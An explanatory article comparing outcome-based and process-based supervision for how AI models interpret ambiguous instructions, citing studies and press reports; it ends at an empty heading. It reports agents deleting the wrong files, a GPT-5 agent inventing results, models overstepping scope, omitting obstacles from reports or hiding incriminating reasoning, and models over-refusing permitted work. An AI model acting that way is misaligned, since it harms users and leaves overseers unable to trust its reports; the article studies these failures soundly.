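# Rewarding the reasoning behind an AI model's interpretive choices, compared with scoring only its behaviour

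## Interpretive choices and what can be scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take instructions in ordinary language, which rarely settles everything. The intended reading of an instruction is what the person meant, as far as the text and context show it. When the words allow several readings, the model has to pick one before it can act, and that pick is its interpretive choice. A misreading is a choice that no careful reader could support from the text and context available to the model. A judgement call is a choice that careful readers could support, even if the person turns out to have meant something else.

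Developers shape interpretive choices in training by scoring what the model produces. A behaviour score (outcome-based supervision) depends only on the final answer or action, while a reasoning score (process-based supervision) depends on the reasons for the choice. Reasoning scores take more work and can fail in ways that behaviour scores don't, so the practical question is whether they separate misreadings from judgement calls better than behaviour scores do.

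### How an instruction leaves readings open

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own, to "clean up the test folder before the release." The folder holds the project's automated tests and a subfolder named old_fixtures (fixtures are the sample data that tests load). The agent deletes old_fixtures. It may have first read in the project notes that a script regenerates the subfolder, or it may have gone by the name alone.

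*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, makes clear coding problems ambiguous by removing the goal, omitting necessary constraints or using vague terms. The developer's instruction is ambiguous in all three ways. It gives no goal, such as a smaller download or a tidier repository, it doesn't specify which files to keep, and "clean up" could mean delete, rename or sort.

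*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worst when instructions were vague about which object to act on. The researchers wrote each of 69 kinds of routine operations task in 32 wordings, keeping the environment and the one correct safe action fixed. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how uniquely it named the object, and how far a mistake would spread. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named object to 8.6% at the vaguest level, where phrases such as "the old one" matched several candidates. Vagueness about the action lowered the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, and raising the stakes barely changed what the agents did. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs with an action touched the wrong object, went further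 than necessary, or both. The study left out the strongest models of 2026, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

An agent that meets such a gap can ask, state an assumption and go ahead, or answer as if there were no gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify research agents. The agent's response does not depend only on the model. When Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini under two harnesses (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer), it asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs under one and 10.5% under the other.

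The closest real parallel to the test folder comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four agents a casual request to tidy a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of obvious trash, and .env.old, which held the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted .env.old. The researchers note that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. When the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios. When the researchers removed only that passage, leaving the agent to infer the limits, the figure rose to 17.1%.

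Not every bad outcome is a matter of interpretation. If the agent had deleted the failing tests to make the test suite pass, no careful reader would defend that as cleaning up. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent running GPT-5 was told to ensure a proposal's acceptance. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. The paper classifies this as a decision made in ambiguity, but the instruction, though vague, could not be read as a request to invent results.

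### How a score changes a model

Training uses scores in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses, so scores affect only which examples are chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader (a person or another model) scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

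Many current models also reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn, through reinforcement learning, to produce a long internal chain of thought first. Users usually do not see this private reasoning. The model's stated reasons, which it gives in the visible answer, are a separate text and may not match the private reasoning.

A behaviour score changes the private reasoning too, although it never looks at it. Write x for the instruction and its context, z for the private reasoning, a for the action and R(a) for a score that depends only on the action and its result. The simplest reinforcement learning update changes the model in proportion to

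R(a) × ∇ log p(z, a | x) = R(a) × [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, z)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text or an action, and ∇ gives the direction of change that raises p fastest. The score multiplies both terms on the right, so rewarding an action also makes everything the model wrote before it more likely next time, whether the reasons were good or bad.

The grader has to interpret as well. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model against a written list of principles. In the first phase, a copy of the model criticises responses in light of a principle, the model revises them, and it is then fine-tuned on the revisions. In the second phase, a grader model judges which of two responses better fits a principle,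 and those judgements are used for reinforcement learning. If the principle is "minimize harm", a grader could count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and it might switch between the two unpredictably. The trained model then learns whichever reading the grader used.

The same paper shows how much the interpretation of a text can change while its wording stays the same. GPT-4, playing a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, was told that the city was under lockdown and locked two passengers in for their safety. When told later that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked more harm than good. Graders of the test folder case could also interpret the same instruction differently. One that takes "clean up" to include deleting whatever a script can rebuild will reward the agent, while one that takes it to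 mean tidying without losing anything will penalise the agent.

### Four cases

The agent's reasoning can be sound or unsound, and the developer can welcome the result or not. Suppose the script works in one world, while in another it broke months ago and nobody corrected the notes. A behaviour score is +1 when the developer loses nothing and −1 when data disappears. The last column shows what an ideal reasoning score would be.

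| Reasoning | Result | What happened | Behaviour score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Welcome | The agent read the notes; the script rebuilds the folder | +1 | High |
| Sound | Unwelcome | The agent read the notes; the script no longer works | −1 | High |
| Unsound | Welcome | The agent went by the name; the script rebuilds the folder | +1 | Low |
| Unsound | Unwelcome | The agent went by the name; the script no longer works | −1 | Low |

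The careful agent and the guessing agent get the same score in each world because both ran the same command and left the same folder missing. A better-designed behaviour score will not distinguish them, since it would still be computed from the action and its result. When the update above uses these scores, training encourages guessing from names whenever the guess is correct and discourages reading the notes whenever the notes are out of date.

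Two things reduce the problem. A grader with the full command log can see whether the agent opened the notes, though not whether anything in them affected the decision. Over thousands of varied tasks, an agent that guesses should also lose data more often than one that reads the notes, so a behaviour score can still favour reading them on average. How much that helps depends on whether the training tasks include enough folders with misleading names. If nearly everything called "old" in training really is disposable, the score will reward guessing.

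Ji and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own benchmark. It compares the system's state before and after each run, together with the commands, against one correct safe action per task. They concede that an agent may sometimes take a "defensible alternative", which the benchmark marks as an error even though it is a judgement call. For the deleted failing tests, by contrast, a behaviour score is enough if it checks that the tests still exist. A score that checked only whether the suite passed would reward the deletion. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure.

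The last column of the table is an ideal that real reasoning scores may miss, because it requires the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the choice. An agent could choose deletion because of the name and then write a good paragraph about regenerable fixtures. OpenAI's system card gives some reason to worry about this, since it reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

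### What each method looks at

Current training methods differ in what they give the grader to score or the model to imitate.

- Behaviour-only penalties look at the final answer or the end state: a folder is missing, a protected file has changed.
- A rubric is a list of criteria, here usually written for one prompt, against which a grader checks the response.
- A rule-based reward combines yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "the response asks before an irreversible deletion", which developers derive from a written policy.
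- A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning.
- Training on a cited specification (a written document that says how the model should behave) starts with reasoning that refers to the document. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) fine-tunes a model on such reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with a grader that has the policy to hand, and describes the whole as a mix of process- and outcome-based supervision.
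- Training on explained examples has the model imitate responses that include the reason for the choice.

Most rubrics and rule-based rewards score only whether the response matches an intended reading, although they are easy to mistake for reasoning scores because they are detailed and have that reading written into them. "Does not delete files that the project cannot regenerate" is a criterion about behaviour, and twenty more like it would still add up to a behaviour score. "Establishes that the folder can be regenerated before deleting it, and relies on that" addresses the reasoning, if the grader has anything to check it against. Anyone judging which kind of supervision a rubric provides therefore has to read its criteria, because the name of the method does not determine it.

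### A current case: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests. The model had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. At times it also failed to say accurately what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

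When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it reported a new behaviour test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks, the next version of Astra fell short on staying within scope in internal tests, though nothing published shows whether these included the same evaluation.

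Alongside the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", where an AI stops before the task is complete, and Jain described the balance between staying in scope and pushing through obstacles as difficult. It is difficult when the score covers only behaviour, because penalising early stops teaches the model to carry on, while penalising overstepping teaches it to stop and ask, even where a careful reader would have carried on. The behaviour described in press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra fits both a model that sincerely took the task to include the permission and one that recognised the limit and went past it, and those faults presumably need different remedies.

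OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety overview, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This complicates scoring a model's stated reasons, because a grader who relied on those reports would not have learned of the obstacles.

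## Telling a misreading from a defensible judgement call

When a model does something other than what the person meant, the cause may be a misreading, a judgement call that went the other way, or a defect in the text, such as two clauses that can't both be satisfied. Training should penalise a misreading but not a judgement call. A defect calls for editing the instruction or specification, because further training on the faulty text will only pass the fault on to the model.

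He et al. provide a good starting point for sorting departures into these three categories, although they had the narrower aim of finding out how much a set of rules leaves open and reducing it.

### What makes a reading reasonable

He and colleagues keep a rule separate from the strategy for reading it. Write C for the rules, s for the scenario (the record of what the model saw and did) and T for an interpretive strategy, such as "stick to the ordinary meaning of the words". A judge applies the rules as read under that strategy and returns a verdict, J(s, T(C)), which here is a yes or no on whether the model complied. A strategy is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

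- **Relevance.** The reading relies on the text of the rules.
- **Groundedness.** The strategy has logical support, legal or practical, for the way it applies them.
- **Consistency.** The reasoning that leads to the verdict is coherent and does not contradict itself.

The same conditions apply to ordinary instructions. Suppose someone in a conversation about quarterly accounts asks for "a short summary for the board". One page and three sentences are both reasonable. Writing twelve pages on the theory that directors like detail fails on relevance, because it disregards the word "short". Taking "board" to mean a circuit board fails on groundedness, because nothing in the conversation supports it. If a model reasons that directors have no time to read and then writes twelve pages, it fails on consistency. The conditions only rule out readings and don't rank the ones that remain.

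### Measuring disagreement

To measure how far the remaining readings pull the verdicts apart, He and colleagues take a panel of reasonable interpreters, work out the share p(y) that returns each verdict y, and compute the Shannon entropy of those shares:

D(s) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With five judges and a yes-or-no verdict, only three values are possible.

| Split | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
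| 5–0 | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) | 0.97 bits |

A single dissenter already raises the entropy to about three quarters of its maximum. Entropy is also symmetrical, so a model's choice scores 0.72 whether four judges support it or only one does. Anyone using entropy to sort departures therefore also needs the vote count.

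For their main experiment, the researchers took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and rephrased each as a requirement on a response. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, from which they set aside 5,000 in English for testing. The judges were five open-weight models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama), all much less capable than the best current models.

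For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios tested. Disagreement was much more common for two of these rules. The judges disagreed in 94% of scenarios about whether a reply clearly recognised a right to universal equality, and in 86% about whether it indicated a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81 bits, which implies that the judges split 3–2 in just over half of all scenarios.

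Some of the difficulty in judging replies against a rule about equality probably has little to do with the meaning of "equality". A reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula neither recognises nor denies a right to equal treatment, so a judge must first decide whether the rule applies at all. Researchers have pointed out that Constitutional AI has no explicit check for whether a rule applies.

They also looked at how the judges interpret a rule without guidance. Each judge gave one verdict with no guidance, one under an instruction to read the rule narrowly (by its plain wording) and one under an instruction to read it broadly (by its purpose). Where the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but this varied by rule. Broad readings entirely dominated for the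 rule on minimising existential risks to humanity, while most judges read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A grader given no instructions about interpretation can therefore still favour narrow or broad readings in ways its designer hasn't chosen.

### Guiding the judges or rewriting the rule

One way to reduce disagreement is to tell every judge how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 strategies for this, most of them adapted from the canons of statutory interpretation in *Reading Law* by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under Negative Implication, for instance, a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention. Under Omitted Case, judges don't extend a rule to matters it doesn't cover, and under Surplus Meaning, every word must contribute to the meaning. The researchers tried all 12 on the five rules the judges had disagreed about most.

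| The response must... | No guidance | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
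| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Guidance usually helped, but no strategy was always best. Negative Implication was the best for two rules and the worst for a third. The paper argues that restricting the permitted strategies can only lower entropy, at least if the judges follow them correctly, because there are fewer to choose from. That is mathematically wrong. If three of the four agreeing judges leave a 4–1 panel, the remaining two split 1–1, and entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit.

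A strategy can also make judges disagree about scenarios on which they had been unanimous. To check for this, the researchers took the average fall in entropy on scenarios where the judges had disagreed and subtracted the average rise on those where they had been unanimous. By that measure, only Surplus Meaning improved the rule about humanity's benefit, although all 12 strategies lowered the rule's overall entropy. The results differ because the net measure gives the small group of previously unanimous scenarios as much weight as the much larger group of contested ones.

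The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this, He and colleagues used a single judge model that applied each of the 12 strategies in turn, and a smaller model that proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model was given contentious examples and proposed ten revisions a round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement among the 12 readings and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text. The best revisions brought entropy close to zero on the 5,000 test conversations. Entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016 for the rule on long-term risks to humanity, and from 0.345 to 0.096 for the rule on privacy, the hardest of the five to improve.

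Part of that gain came from changing what a rule requires. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the selected revision requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the spreadsheet reply supports those who disagreed, since it easily passes the revised rule and arguably fails the original.

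The version that relied on prompting alone departed further from the original, turning the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can presumably agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, so the revision achieves the agreement that the entropy score rewards, but it drops the original requirement. He and colleagues accept that refinement improves consistency but does not guarantee that the new text matches what the rule's author intended.

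### Where the measure misleads

A rule's entropy depends heavily on whether the panel consists of different models or of one model applying different strategies. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other, yet it was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model applied the 12 strategies. The rule against torture was among the most contentious across strategies, but the five models disagreed about it in only 24% of scenarios. A designer who tested rules by varying the instructions to a single judge would have approved the equality rule and redrafted the torture rule.

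An example in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) shows that a model's attempts can agree even when a task is ambiguous. The researchers had Qwen3.6-Flash turn descriptions of programming tasks into specifications in two formal languages. For one task, the attempts agreed strongly within each language, but the specifications in one language conflicted with those in the other because the description left unclear how to treat an empty word. Attempts in only one of the languages would have suggested that the task was clear.

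Ordinary mistakes distort the figure in the other direction. If each of five judges gets a clear case wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, the panel will fail to be unanimous in 41% of clear cases. Disagreement in half the scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of a bad rule than it sounds. A 3–2 split is much stronger evidence that the text leaves something open, because mistakes alone would produce one in only about 8% of clear cases.

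Agreement doesn't show that a reading is correct, either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered these refusals wrong, because the specification tells models to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and includes a closely similar example, about a tobacco company, in which the model should comply. Judges can also share an error. The panel used by He and colleagues came from only three model families and consistently favoured broad readings, so five votes for a broad reading are weaker evidence than five independent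 opinions would be.

Disagreement between models is still a useful guide to where a specification may be defective. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if five quite different replies all breach a specification, the specification is probably at fault. Three evaluator models, deciding by majority vote, found such breaches in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The estimate is sensitive to the evaluators. When an objection from any one of them was enough, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%. The evaluators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers found that most of the evaluators' disputes came from different interpretations of the specification rather than from oversights.

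None of these figures shows why a particular model chose as it did. Entropy, like a behaviour score, is the same for a careful agent and one that guesses, if both take the same action. The judges used by He and colleagues didn't give reasons either, because the prompt told them to answer without explanation. The experiment therefore didn't test the consistency condition, which concerns the reasoning behind a verdict.

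### Correctness and reasonableness in court

Courts that review officials' decisions have a well-developed practice of examining reasons. Canadian judges apply one of two standards. In correctness review, the judge works out the right answer and overturns any decision that differs from it. Reasonableness review is more deferential. It focuses on the decision actually made, including the reasoning process and the outcome, according to Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions*.

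The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian intelligence officers living there under false Canadian identities. People born in Canada are generally citizens, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The Registrar of Citizenship applied the exception and cancelled his citizenship certificate. Her reading fits the literal wording, since spies are employees of a foreign government. But even under the deferential standard, the court held it unreasonable to apply the exception to parents who had no diplomatic privileges and immunities.

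*Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, describes the two main ways a decision fails. Its reasoning may be irrational, for example circular or built on a false dilemma, or the relevant law and facts may not justify the decision. The first test resembles He and colleagues' consistency condition, and the second largely overlaps with relevance and groundedness. But a court applies these tests to the official's stated reasons, whereas an entropy score comes from other readers' verdicts.

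Canadian courts review administrative decisions for reasonableness by default. They apply a correctness standard where the legislature has asked for it, for instance by creating a right of appeal on questions of law. They also apply it to constitutional questions, general questions of central importance to the legal system, and disputes over the boundaries between administrative bodies. A developer could similarly apply a correctness standard to a few questions where a wrong reading does irreversible damage, and reasonableness to everything else.

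In 2025 the court applied the test in *Pepa v. Canada*. An immigration tribunal had held that a woman who arrived on a valid permanent resident visa could lose her right of appeal because of the timing of the decision against her. BLG's *Appeal right or appeal wrong?* (2025) reports that the court found only one interpretation reasonable, and that the tribunal had not adopted it. The tribunal had cited precedents, but Administrative Law Matters' *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies* quotes the court as requiring more than "a few citations" to cases about a different provision. A grader of model reasoning might also require more than citations, since a model can cite a clause without showing that it applies.

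*Pepa* also shows that judges can disagree even when the majority sees only one reasonable answer. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025), seven judges would have allowed the appeal and two would have dismissed it. That 7–2 split has an entropy of 0.76 bits, more than a 4–1 split among five judges.

Critics worry that judges who start by asking whether a decision was reasonable end up asking whether they agree with it. Two of the nine judges in *Vavilov* objected that the new approach gave judges, in the words of the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, "too much room to substitute their own decisions". Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but its starting to look like correctness*, a law-firm commentary on a later case, raises the same concern in its title. It advises courts to guard against this by reading the decision-maker's reasons before studying the legal background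 for themselves. Graders can likewise read the model's reasoning before they learn the intended reading, because a grader who learns the intended reading first will tend to find every other reading careless.

### Judging explanations instead of counting votes

Research on annotator disagreement directly compares the two approaches. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and label the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. They often disagree, sometimes because the sentences support more than one label and sometimes because an annotator made a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written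 them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

The researchers then ranked the labels from most to least suspicious by several methods and used average precision to measure how close to the top the real errors came. Random ranking scored 14.7%, counting the votes of 100 crowd workers scored 32.5%, and counting those of the four annotators scored 40.8%. Adding up the other annotators' verdicts on the explanations scored 46.5%, so judging reasons worked somewhat better than counting votes. But a method that combined vote counts with statistics from training a small model scored 50.4% without using the explanations.

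Legitimate disagreement remained after the explanations were checked. When the researchers removed the labels whose explanations the other annotators had rejected, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the remaining items still had 1.28 labels on average. *EVADE* (2025) extends the approach to explanations written by language models, which would make it much cheaper. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-3's explanations were fluent but didn't always support the label, which is a reason to have someone check them.

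### Sorting a departure into a bin

These pieces fit together into a procedure.

1. **Fix the record.** Collect the text and context that the model had at the time, and nothing that came to light later. Write down, in a sentence each, the reading it acted on and the reading the person meant. If the model's reasoning shows that it recognised a limit and went past it, the problem is disobedience and these bins don't apply.
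2. **Test the model's reading.** Make the best case for it from the record and apply the three conditions. If no case survives, it is a misreading.
3. **Test the intended reading in the same way.** If a careful reader could not have recovered it from the record, or if every possible response would breach some part of the text, the text has a defect. A departure can involve both a misreading and a defect.
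4. **Where both readings survive, ask a panel.** Use judges from different model families, or people, and don't tell them which reading the person meant. Ask for reasons and discard any verdict whose reasons fail the conditions. One well-argued vote for the model's reading is enough to rule out a misreading.
5. **Check whether the text caused the split.** If the same division recurs across different cases, and a small rewording that the text's author accepts would settle it, record a defect. Otherwise it is a judgement call.

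The last step needs the author because some vagueness is deliberate. He et al. acknowledge that broad wording can be a legitimate choice when a rule has to cover unforeseen circumstances. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when vagueness is accidental and nobody repairs it, the decision passes to the annotators and training algorithms that rank the model's outputs. Whether the case is a judgement call or a defect in the wording, the model is not penalised.

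One of Zhang and colleagues' cases reaches step 5. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one whose contents were accurate. Two of the evaluators, both relying on the specification's text, disagreed about whether this complied. o3 accepted the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. If other requests for selective accounts divide the evaluators similarly, and OpenAI would accept an added sentence on omissions, the specification has a defect.

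An item from *VariErr NLI* is harder to classify. The first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", and later withdrew the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Under Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, the label is an error. Under step 4, it is a judgement call if the two supporters can also give reasons that meet the conditions; their acceptance alone is not enough. It is doubtful that they can, because "as low as" sets no upper limit.

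The bin describes the choice, so the quality of the model's own reasons needs a separate entry. Step 2 asks for the best case that anyone could make, so if an agent deletes a folder because of its name, the deletion can still count as a judgement call if project notes the agent never opened support it. A Canadian court can set aside a decision for bad reasoning alone, and a reasoning score should likewise penalise bad reasoning even when the choice is defensible.

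## Penalising only the final behaviour

To set up a behaviour-only penalty, the developer picks tasks whose intended reading is known, checks what the model did against it, and attaches a number to each result. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a small and very clear example out of shopping dialogues. A customer mentions an item, say a jacket, and several items in the shop may fit. The model can name one, or it can first ask about a property such as brand or price. Naming the right item earns +1, naming a wrong one earns −1, and each question costs 0.1. The average reward therefore depends on two quantities only:

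average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

### Guessing, asking and the price of a question

Suppose an instruction has two defensible readings, A and B. Given everything in the text and context, the person means A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The model scores +1 if it acts on the reading the person meant and −1 if it acts on the other. Asking a question always reveals which one the person meant, but reduces the score by c.

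| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Acts on A | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Acts on B | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Asks first | 1 − c |

Asking is the best policy when c, the penalty for asking, is below 0.8. If c is higher, or nobody in the training environment can answer questions, the best policy is to act on A every time. A model that acted on A in 60% of cases, to match the share of people who mean A, would have an average score of only 0.04. Training therefore pushes the model towards the majority reading, and everyone who meant B gets the wrong result.

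A small penalty for asking causes the opposite problem. If the person means the likelier reading with probability p and a wrong guess loses m points, asking has the higher expected score whenever its penalty c is below (1 − p)(1 + m). With c at 0.1 and m at 1, the model should act without asking only when it is more than 95% sure. A developer alarmed by deleted folders might raise m to 9, which raises the threshold to 99%. In the shopping game, a needless question loses 0.1, while guessing between two equally likely items loses 0.9 compared with asking. A model that can't tell whether a request is ambiguous should therefore ask once it sees a one-in-ten chance of ambiguity.

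Whether a model guesses or over-asks thus depends heavily on the penalty for asking, which the developer may have picked with little evidence of how much an interruption bothers the user. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward accuracy minus a penalty for each question and each word of the final answer, and tell the model both penalties before it responds. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has, the model can guess that the user means the men's team, answer for both teams or ask which one. Prompting alone did not get Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to adjust to the penalties, even with instructions to reason about them. After training, it adjusted to them and could also handle penalties it had not seen before. Somebody still has to know the right penalties, and Berant and colleagues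 leave inferring them from users to future work.

Another remedy is to reward questions according to what they achieve. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method in which a frozen model predicts the known correct answer twice, with and without the clarifying question in the conversation. The question's reward is the change in the prediction, so a question that makes no difference gets no reward from this term.

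The training method matters too. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a small add-on that only chooses between a question and an answer, both already written by a frozen language model. The add-on asked the optimal number of questions more consistently than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, although both learned from the same kind of reward.

### Bad luck scores the same as a bad reading

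If the model acts on A for good reasons but the person meant B, it gets −1, the same reward as for a misreading. The two differ on average, since a misreading always gets −1 and A averages 0.2. But the rewards for A vary so much that it takes about a hundred comparable episodes for their average to be two standard errors above zero. If each training prompt has one fixed target, repeated attempts at this prompt don't help either, because A gets −1 every time.

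Sometimes the target is arbitrary. In 23% of the ambiguous training episodes in the shopping game, nothing later in the dialogue narrowed down which item the customer meant, so Khebour and Krishnaswamy picked one at random. A model could ask which item it was, but it lost a point if it guessed a different one.

Scoring only behaviour can also reward lucky guesses. Berant and colleagues noticed that their highest-scoring conversations might contain guesses that happened to be right. They therefore averaged the reward for each sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, over all the annotated interpretations of a query, and trained on the best conversations that followed the sequence with the highest average. This keeps lucky guesses out of the training data when asking has the higher average, but when answering directly does, the method still keeps the best conversation for each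 interpretation, including lucky guesses. It also needs a list of plausible interpretations for every query, so somebody has to do much of the interpretive work beforehand.

### People make the same mistake

Human scorers can also be swayed by outcomes when they are asked to judge reasoning. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decided on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew. They gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

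In a later experiment in the same paper, the worse decision had the better outcome. Participants imagined that another student was choosing card decks on behalf of them both, and that a red card would win them $20 each. In one version, the student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but much less sense after a red card. On average, participants still put more trust in the student who switched after a red card. Among the 29 who read that the student won twice, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. Among the 29 who read that the student lost twice, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

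*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias in a much larger sample. Each of 692 people online read one version of the bypass case. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. The gap was 0.77 when the patient made the decision, and 0.64 among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought that outcomes should count, so for many of them the effect reflects a principle they would defend. Neither study included a group that heard no outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

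A developer who shows people the outcome before they grade a model's reasoning may get something close to a behaviour score. An obvious precaution is to withhold the outcome until they have graded the reasoning.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. They add that this is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Both conditions can hold for language models, whose private reasoning may be missing or unfaithful, and this is a large part of the case for scoring behaviour.

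### Why developers score behaviour anyway

A check on whether old_fixtures still exists gives the same result however well the agent argues for deleting it. The result is also the same if the agent's report leaves out known obstacles, as GPT-6.2 Astra's sometimes did. An agent can influence its score more easily when another model grades a written answer, because the answer itself can contain persuasive arguments.

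Behaviour scores also require less labelling. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, training by imitation needs the right move at every point in a dialogue, while reinforcement learning needs only the result of each episode. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the step-by-step labels used to train a process reward model aren't available for clarifying questions.

The third advantage is that a behaviour score gives the model no direct incentive to make its private reasoning look good, though scoring the output can still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning. The evidence is mixed on whether unscored reasoning stays informative.

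### When the reasoning stops mattering

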